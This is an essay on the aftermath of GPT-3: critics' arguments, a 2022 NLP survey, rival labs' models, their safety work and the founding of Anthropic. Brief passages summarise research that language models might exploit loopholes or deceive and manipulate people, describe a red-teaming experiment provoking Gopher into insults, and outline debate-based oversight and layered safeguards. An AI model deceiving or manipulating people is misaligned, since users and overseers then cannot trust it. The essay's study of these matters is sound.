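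In a reply quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had changed. Alexander had already granted that the reruns did not prove Marcus wrong about what intelligence requires. The reruns did show that one model's failures are a poor guide to the next model's.

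### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. This objection did not depend on finding mistakes in a model's output. They wrote about GPT-3's predecessors, but the argument also covers GPT-3. The paper won an award at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2020.

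They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M is the set of pairs of expressions and intents that go together. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Because a language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, Bender and Koller conclude that the data gives the model too little information to work out which intents belong with which expressions.

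They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in, pretending to be B. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words to any object.

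Bender and Koller partly acknowledge a weak point in their argument. Someone had pointed out to them that computer code on the internet includes tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. They accept that a learner could in principle get some of the meaning of a programming language from these tests, but only if its designers had equipped it to recognise them. A critic can reply that ordinary text also contains many things that work like tests, including sums with answers, recipes with results and questions with correct answers. How much of the world a model can reconstruct from such text is an empirical question that their definition of meaning does not answer.

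Bender and Koller made one prediction that people could check. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. OpenAI had published GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition about five weeks before the conference. GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, which Bender and Koller could call extra help, but it also got 76.9% of those sums right with no examples.

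This does not refute their central thesis, since a model can add correctly without grasping anybody's intent. But a thesis compatible with both right and wrong answers is not much use for forecasting what a larger model will do. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, the psychologist Steven Pinker tried to draw a practical consequence from a similar idea. Pinker wrote that GPT-3 has no way to represent intentions and "that's why no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email", but people now use language models to answer email.

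### Aeroplanes and the moon

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models, as Futurism reported in October 2020. He compared scaling them up to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", according to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020). The planes might break altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

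LeCun's evidence came from trials by Nabla, a medical technology company co-founded by two former Facebook colleagues. GPT-3 was useful for finding information in long documents, but it overlooked a 6 p.m. deadline when handling a patient's appointment request and gave reckless advice about suicide. Nabla judged it "nowhere near" ready to help much in healthcare. OpenAI would have agreed, since its own guidelines classed healthcare as high-stakes and did not support using GPT-3 for diagnosis.

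Nabla's trials support the claim that GPT-3 was weak, at least as a medical assistant. They provide very little evidence about LeCun's broader claim that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models is like trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying aeroplanes. That comparison doesn't predict that scaling will stop working, because the aeroplanes keep flying higher. In 2022 LeCun told ZDNET, in *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, that the leading approaches in deep learning, including large language models, were "necessary but not sufficient". Better language models do not refute that. Testing it would require seeing how far such models get and then agreeing on whether anything added to them counts as a different approach.

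### Cost, bias and misuse

The most influential case against scaling as a priority came from Bender, Timnit Gebru (who co-led Google's ethical AI team) and two co-authors. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) asks whether language models can be too big. It uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

Most of the argument is about harm. Training large models uses a lot of energy and money, and the environmental damage often falls on people who don't benefit. Text scraped from the web over-represents the people who post most and contains plenty of prejudice, which a model can reproduce. Hundreds of billions of words are also too many for anyone to check properly. Because the output is fluent, readers tend to trust it, and people can use a model to cheaply produce extremist material to spread. Bender and colleagues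 recommend weighing the environmental damage and expense before starting, choosing and documenting training text carefully "rather than ingesting everything on the web", and looking for research directions other than ever larger models.

The paper became famous partly because of Gebru's departure from Google. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper because she refused to take her name off it. Google described her departure as a resignation.

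GPT-3's successes do not refute most of these criticisms. A more fluent model is better at producing propaganda, and a more useful one exposes more people to any biases it has. Supporters of scaling could argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, or that developers can reduce the harms by filtering and further training, but benchmark scores cannot settle these arguments about values and remedies. The paper also mostly described risks that existing models already posed, whereas people in AI safety worried mainly about systems that nobody had built yet.

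### What language researchers believed in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured how common these views were two years after GPT-3. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. That was about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that criterion.

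| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field should make more use of insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |

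The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought almost half of their colleagues believed in scaling, but fewer than one in five did. The survey supports Gwern's complaint, in an essay from the month it opened, that scaling was still a minority view and that its opponents had nonetheless convinced themselves they were a powerless minority.

The first statement is a strong one, however, because it covers any important problem and all the computing power and data that could exist this century, without new techniques. Many who rejected it still took recent progress seriously. In the same survey, 57% agreed that large-scale models were a significant step towards AGI, and 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents who saw too much focus on scale also tended to think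 that private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43). Some of them may have objected partly to who could afford the research.

The sample was not representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. This imbalance probably did not create the majority against scaling, and a more balanced sample might have been even more sceptical. American respondents were about twice as likely as European ones to think that a text-only model could understand language, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling.

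### The record since

GPT-3 was unreliable, as its critics said, but many of their examples soon became outdated. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says it is common for a model to fail consistently at some task and for a larger model trained in the same way to succeed.

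Forecasts that reasoning would stay weak were less accurate. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, "and little will come of it". In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems require full written proofs, so a model cannot solve them by guessing a number.

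In early 2025, Marcus still maintained that he had been right to warn in 2022 that scaling would run out. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) replies that it will run out at some point but "clearly hasn't yet". Whether that is true depends on what counts as scaling, because laboratories have done more than enlarge GPT-3.

Instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests, was the first big addition. In OpenAI's March 2022 paper on the method, human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The small model was much better at giving people what they had asked for, though it did not know more than GPT-3. Alexander called the newer model in his experiment "bigger", but Marcus's reply refers to it as InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for its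 instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. If Marcus was right, the 4.5 out of 6 is evidence for better training at least as much as for size.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more compute at run time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually clear figures for how much this training can improve results. Its base model, which had learned only by predicting text, solved 15.6% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning, the same network, with no added parameters, solved 71.0%, or 86.7% when it tried each problem many times and the most common answer counted.

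The base model still mattered. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, the smaller model scored only 47.0% on the same competition. The comparison is imperfect because the two models came from different companies and differed in more than size, but it suggests that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. Reinforcement learning may help so much because it rewards good reasoning directly, whereas good reasoning barely lowers the prediction error, as Gwern had pointed out.

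Nobody can say exactly how much of the progress since 2020 came from larger pretraining, because companies train their models in several stages and seldom publish separate results for each. Pretraining gave the models most of their knowledge and fluency, but the largest published gains in following instructions and in mathematics came from what developers did after pretraining.

Progress therefore did not follow the strictest version of the scaling hypothesis, in which laboratories only have to keep enlarging a text predictor. A looser version has done well. The same general kind of network has kept improving with more compute and general-purpose training methods, without the built-in linguistic structure that half of the 2022 respondents thought some important problems would require. Nostalgebraist had also written in 2020 that transformers would need "more effective ways of querying them",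 such as fine-tuning, to play any part in AGI, which was a better forecast than the one about reasoning.

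## How did rival AI laboratories respond to GPT-3?

OpenAI's main rivals built their own models on the same scale. Gwern's forecast that few organisations would change their approach, let alone start an "arms race", looked right for some months. But DeepMind started training a larger model in November 2020, within six months of the GPT-3 paper, and announced it about a year later.

### The models that followed

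Few developers said when they had trained their models, so most of the training dates below are blank.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Trained | Announced or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners (China) | 200 billion | – | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | – | May 2021 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | – | May 2021, paper January 2022 |
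| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | – | June 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | – | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 billion | – | Autumn 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | – | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | November–December 2020 | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | 260 billion | – | December 2021 |
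| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | – | February 2022 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | – | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | – | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | November 2021–January 2022 | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience (international) | 176 billion | March–July 2022 | July 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (China) | 130 billion | May–July 2022 | August 2022 |

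Parameter counts can be a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but took much less compute. Some laboratories also built sparse models, in which only part of the network works on each token. One of these, Google's Switch Transformer, had 1.7 trillion parameters but took less compute than Gopher, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021).

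Ben Cottier applied a stricter test in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counting a model as "GPT-3-like" only if it used its whole network to process every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Nine models met this test before Meta released OPT in May 2022, and their developers made none of them widely available for download. EleutherAI let anyone download its models, but they were far smaller than GPT-3.

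Most organisations lacked the money and expertise to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million in compute, more than twice the figure Andy Jones had used in the overhang argument. Trial runs and earlier experiments brought the estimated total to about $49 million, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million. Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3 two years later, spent less, perhaps $6 million in total, partly because chips had improved. Its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI.

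### What outsiders could not see

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's chips. By the same formula used for GPT-3, that comes to about 5.0 × 10²³ operations, 1.6 times as many as OpenAI had used. Gopher beat the best published results from other language models on about 81% of the tasks where Rae and colleagues could compare them.

DeepMind was only weeks from starting to train Gopher when Gwern noted on 26 October 2020 that nobody had published a rival to GPT-3. Gopher had been finished for about four months when Jones concluded the following spring that less had happened than the overhang argument predicted. Gwern and Jones were both right about what laboratories had published, but publications were about a year behind the laboratories' internal work.

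Testing Gopher and writing it up took time, but Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published the paper nine months earlier, and suggests that it held the paper back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. By the same method, OpenAI's delay with GPT-3 was about four months. Delaying publication for safety reasons also makes it harder for others to see how fast the field is moving.

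### How much of this did GPT-3 cause?

Some of this work had started before GPT-3. Google described a chatbot called Meena in a paper in January 2020, and the Meena team later built LaMDA. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalls that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon afterwards. He says the work gained more support within DeepMind because of GPT-3.

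Rethink Priorities comes to a similar view. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they didn't know how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with size. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. That estimate rests largely on interviews and judgement, but if it is about right, GPT-3 sped up a change that was already coming.

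Gwern wrote that by May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. The richest laboratories had changed their approach, even though most language researchers still rejected the scaling hypothesis.

Whether this was an arms race depends on the standard. Gwern worried that Chinese laboratories had started hiding their work as part of one, but found the Chinese models seen so far underwhelming. Spending also stayed far below Jones's forecast of projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months. PaLM, the biggest training run in the table, used 780 billion tokens:

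6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion training tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is eight times GPT-3's compute, after nearly two years.

### Why Google kept its chatbot from the public

Laboratories were much less eager to release these models than to build them. At Google, the engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, asked the company to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, to open a public demonstration, and to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

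Google gave similar reasons in public. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other. In its *LaMDA* announcement, Google warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a model trained on carefully vetted text. It called minimising such risks its "highest priority".

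Current and former employees told Fox Business that Google executives also feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, the source of most of its parent company's revenue. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was at Google at the time, recalls in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics". They expected LaMDA to keep making things up, never to be safe, and to undermine the search business. Suleyman had wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, so his account is not neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) traces the large companies' nervousness partly to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler.

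Safety and business reasons for holding back a chatbot are hard to separate, because one that invents facts is bad for its users and embarrassing for a search company. The timing of Google's change of mind suggests that business mattered a good deal. In February 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google announced a chatbot called Bard and explained that there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Language models still made things up, but Google now had more to lose by holding them back.

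Google also lost De Freitas and Shazeer because of its caution. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play famous people. Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google later fired for publicising his belief that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his belief caused controversy internally.

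DeepMind kept Gopher for its own researchers. Sample conversations show why it might not have wanted the public to rely on the model. Gopher named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open, denied that South America has any French-speaking territory, and got a famous mathematical identity wrong. When a researcher asked whether it was uncertain about any of these answers, it replied that it was not.

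Meta was less cautious and put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT, online for American adults in August 2022. Gwern had predicted in a May essay that the giants would be "too terrified of PR" to give people direct access to their strongest models. Gwern now calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction, but it described Google well for another six months.

### What the laboratories published about harm

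DeepMind published the most substantial work on risk. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, March 2021) challenged the idea that a system could do little serious harm if it could only produce text. It argued that if designers specified such a system's goal badly, the system might exploit loopholes in the goal, or deceive and manipulate people. These dangers were close to what people in AI safety feared, but this was a discussion paper by six researchers.

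A much longer catalogue came out in December 2021, the same month as the Gopher paper. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks and marks each as already observed or only anticipated. The list includes discrimination, leaks of private information, bad medical advice, cheaper disinformation, help with cyberattacks, users who trust a human-sounding chatbot too much, and lost jobs. The team started in autumn 2020, around the time Gopher went into training, so the work was not an afterthought. This was DeepMind's fullest account of the dangers of language models, but the team deliberately left out superintelligence and any risk that depended on abilities several years away, which together made up most of what worried people in AI safety.

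DeepMind also tested Gopher itself and found that, given a toxic prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones, though they were also better at recognising it. The trend mostly disappeared when researchers began a conversation with instructions to be polite and respectful, but the instructions gave only weak protection. In a separate experiment, DeepMind researchers had one copy of Gopher write questions designed to provoke another, which responded by insulting the user and telling discriminatory jokes.

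Rae and colleagues argue that developers can deal with many harms after the main training, through fine-tuning, monitoring and limits on use. Large models are expensive, so laboratories train them rarely, and a mistake in training takes a long time to fix. Dealing with harms after training is a reasonable approach to offensive output, but it also gave laboratories a reason to build first and work out the safeguards later.

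Google tried one such safeguard on LaMDA. Crowdworkers labelled responses as safe or unsafe according to a list of rules, and researchers used the labels to train a classifier. LaMDA then produced several possible replies, the classifier removed the unsafe ones, and the system picked the best of the rest. The researchers also trained LaMDA to look up facts with a search tool. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, found that making the model bigger improved conversation quality much more than safety or factual accuracy. The extra training helped with both, but they remained below human level. These results support Google's stated reason for caution, since they suggest that scaling alone would not have made the chatbot safe.

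### Comparing the two efforts

None of these laboratories published a safety budget, so any comparison has to use rough substitutes. One is compute, which Rae and colleagues list for each of their tests of Gopher. The toxicity and bias tests used about 0.1% as much compute as training. That figure understates the emphasis on safety, because testing a model takes far less compute than training it, and all the tests together used only 0.75% as much. Toxicity and bias accounted for about 15% of the testing compute, and nearly all the rest went to measuring what Gopher could do.

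The gap looks smaller when measured by number of authors. The Gopher paper has 80 and the catalogue of harms has 23, and 11 people worked on both. But Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical GPT-3-like project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on staff, whereas a catalogue of risks needs almost no compute, so the gap in spending must have been much wider. Google managers promised in May 2021 to double the company's AI ethics group, a few months after it had "ousted some prominent researchers who were examining the risks" (Fortune, 2023).

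DeepMind's researchers argued that part of the Gopher project counted as safety work. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on language. In one, two AI systems debate a question while a human judges, and in another, AI helps people break a task into pieces small enough to check. Testing these ideas properly requires a model that can follow an argument, and Rae and colleagues call such research "a central motivation" for their work. They were probably sincere, since Irving had worked on the debate proposal before joining DeepMind. But Gopher was just as useful for making AI more capable, and DeepMind had built it long before such experiments got past an early stage.

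Rival laboratories' response to GPT-3 was muted mainly on safety. Within two years, companies on three continents had built at least nine models of its class. They also did real safety work, but they spent far less on it, and it mostly concerned the harms of existing chatbots, with little on how to control the much stronger systems that continued scaling might produce.

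## How far did GPT-3 lead to the founding of Anthropic?

Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, several of the people who built it left to start Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company and now competes directly with OpenAI. The founders' belief in scaling and their quarrels with OpenAI's leaders were both older than GPT-3, so it was probably not the root cause. But it made the quarrels worse, and it gave the founders a reason to hurry and investors a reason to trust them with a lot of money.

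### Who left, and when

Several people who worked on GPT-3 and the research behind it went to Anthropic. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on the scaling-law paper of January 2020, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei, who had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, became Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who had earlier helped run OpenAI's language project, became its president. Others stayed at OpenAI, including Alec Radford, whose research laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

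OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December, crediting him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. A "handful" of colleagues were leaving with him to start a new project. They had told OpenAI that it would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong post sharing the news, asked whether anyone knew what the project was.

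Anthropic launched publicly on 28 May 2021, a year to the day after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, with $124 million from investors. The company listed GPT-3 first among its team's earlier research, and planned "computationally-intensive research" to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer (Anthropic, 2021).

Counts of the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic vary. The founders say seven left together. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts at least nine besides the Amodeis, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* counts about twelve. More people probably followed in the months between the resignations and the launch.

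### The founders' explanation

At first the founders described leaving OpenAI as a positive choice and said little against the company. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela says they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed with each other. Dario calls the bet "scaling plus safety". They had been pursuing it as one group within OpenAI, and wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

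In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei says the founders believed that models would keep getting better with more compute, with "almost no end to this". They also thought scaling had to be accompanied by separate safety research, because nobody can tell models "what their values are just by pouring more compute into them".

Amodei did not hold the strictest version of the scaling hypothesis. He told the Future of Life Institute that simply enlarging a text predictor was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Most people who write about chess online are amateurs, for example, so a perfect imitation of their writing would not play like a world champion. He expected to need other methods too, such as reinforcement learning, and to scale those up as well, which is close to what laboratories have since done.

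Amodei later put far more weight on trust when explaining why he left OpenAI. In a podcast covered by NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he says that OpenAI's leaders were starting to accept the case for scaling, but that he doubted they were serious about "doing AI the right way". He led the GPT-3 project, but according to The Decoder he came to see that people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he says there were real disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He says he left because he thought the leaders were dishonest about their values and motives.

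Amodei has an obvious interest in this version, since Anthropic and OpenAI now compete for customers and both plan to sell shares to the public. But his earlier politeness doesn't prove much either, because in 2022 he was running a small company that would have gained little from a public fight with a larger one.

Altman rejects the charge. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Fortune (2026) reports. But Mira Murati, whose job at OpenAI expanded to cover research when Amodei left, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati has since founded a competitor to OpenAI, so she isn't neutral, but she stayed at OpenAI for years after the split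 and had no part in Anthropic. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, but its verdict was about Musk's claims and does not settle why Anthropic's founders left.

### Amodei's own part in scaling GPT

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao gives Amodei much more responsibility for the race to build large models. His interest in language models grew out of safety research. In 2017 one of his teams trained a simulated figure to do backflips by having people judge its attempts. Amodei wanted to try the method on something more useful, ideally a model that could hold "a meaningful conversation about human values". GPT-1 was too weak for that, so he and Radford worked together to build larger models.

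After GPT-2, OpenAI had a problem. It had warned publicly that people might misuse the model, and a bigger one would make the danger worse. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible anyway and then not release the result immediately. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build much larger language models soon, whatever OpenAI does.
2. If OpenAI builds one first, and makes it as large as possible, it will be well ahead of everyone else.
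3. It can use that lead to make the model safe before a less careful competitor releases one.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up in smaller steps, which they considered more scientific and predictable. But Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman supported Amodei.

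The third step was the weak point, because Amodei did not decide when OpenAI would release GPT-3. The company announced a commercial API two weeks after publishing the paper, and the paper itself showed competitors what to build. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members that Altman had treated both the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 as settled, while letting people who objected believe they still had a say.

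If Hao is right, GPT-3 was both the founders' greatest success at OpenAI and one of their main grievances. But Hao does not think the split was only about safety. According to the book, Amodei also wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values, and Anthropic has differed from OpenAI more in style than in substance.

### The quarrels with Greg Brockman

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished in March 2026, traces the conflict to a shared house in San Francisco in 2016. The Amodeis lived there with Holden Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, often visited. He thought AI companies should tell the whole American public what was coming, but Dario Amodei thought they should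 tell the government first.

They clashed more seriously in 2017, when Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason and considered resigning. The next year he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job, which Amodei saw as a conflicting promise.

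They then fought over whether Brockman could join the language model project. Both Amodeis refused, and Daniela, who was leading the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let him in. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford, who felt caught in a fight between executives. Brockman stayed off the project. Dario also felt that he got too little credit, and was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

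By early 2020 OpenAI's leaders were shouting at each other. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. In March he asked the executives to review one another in writing, which started another fight. When Altman went to Dario Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

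Hagey relies mostly on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, who were recalling events from up to ten years earlier during a public feud between the two companies. A long memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is firmer evidence. It contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. OpenAI's announcement that month also mentioned research and products as the difference, so the disagreement about the company's purpose was real, as was the personal dislike.

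### Would they have left without GPT-3?

Belief in scaling does not by itself explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, since they could have pursued scaling there. Amodei dates his own belief in scaling to 2019, when work on GPT-2 gave his team the "first glimmers of the scaling laws". OpenAI's leaders then backed him in building the largest model anyone had tried.

The personal quarrels also mostly predated GPT-3. Every fight that Hagey dates happened before the paper came out in May 2020, and in 2017 Amodei had already thought about leaving. But some of the fights were over who controlled the language models, which people would probably have cared about less if the models had seemed less promising.

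Distrust of Altman is harder to separate from GPT-3, because the model's release was one of the decisions that Amodei's group thought he had rigged. GPT-3 caused the dispute within OpenAI in 2020, but another product might have caused it later, since OpenAI needed money and Microsoft had invested a billion dollars.

GPT-3 and the scaling laws most clearly affected when Anthropic was founded. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a new laboratory was "on a clock". Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, about two and a half times what Rethink Priorities estimated the whole GPT-3 project cost. A group that waited a few years would have needed far more money to catch up.

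Amodei would quite likely have broken with OpenAI's leaders even without GPT-3, but it is much less likely that he and his colleagues would have had a company with $124 million five months later. They might instead have joined other laboratories or started a smaller research group that worked on other people's models.

### Who paid for Anthropic

Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's 2021 funding round was 6.5 times the size of an average first major round. In April 2022 the company, by then about 40 people, announced a much larger round of $580 million, mainly for computing infrastructure to study large models. Most of the named investors in the two rounds had ties to AI safety or to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, whose members took the dangers of AI seriously early on.

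| Investor | Round | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | 2021 (lead), 2022 | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute and had funded AI safety research for years |
| Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook | 2021 | Main source of Open Philanthropy's money |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | 2021, 2022 | Nonprofit that funds work on risks from new technologies |
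| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | 2021 | Weaker: chaired a US commission on AI and national security |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | 2022 (lead) | Prominent effective altruist whose new charitable fund supported AI safety |
| Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, colleagues of Bankman-Fried | 2022 | Both involved in effective altruism |

James McClave also invested in both rounds. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, another company building the technology he worried about, before Google bought it in 2014.

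The list suggests that GPT-3 mostly moved people who were already worried about AI. They now had a team to support that had built large models, and they funded it generously. Google, Salesforce and Amazon invested later. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Karnofsky also had personal ties to both companies. He had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife was now president of Anthropic. Moskovitz was the main donor to the philanthropy Karnofsky ran. This does not show that anybody acted improperly, but many of the people best placed to judge whether Anthropic was good for safety had invested in it or had family there.

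### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Some people in AI safety think Anthropic's founders made the problem worse. In their view, the damage began at OpenAI, where the team built GPT-2 and GPT-3 as fast as it could and then published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper. After that, the same people started another laboratory that needed huge amounts of compute and had to compete to pay for it. The critics add that calling this safety work attracted engineers and donors who might otherwise have opposed it.

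The founders reply that nobody can study the dangers of large models without having such models. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei cites the sudden improvement in arithmetic at GPT-3's size. Dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, so he wanted to study such jumps while they were still harmless. Daniela Amodei adds that small models tend to ramble when they can't answer a question, while larger ones may produce a convincing argument for a false answer.

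Anthropic also wanted to test several kinds of safeguard on the same models. Suppose that one method catches 90% of a model's bad behaviour. If another also catches 90%, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, then

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

and only 1% gets past both. If the two methods miss the same cases, 10% still gets through, however good each looks by itself. Amodei gave this as the reason for working on very different methods at once, including training on human feedback, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

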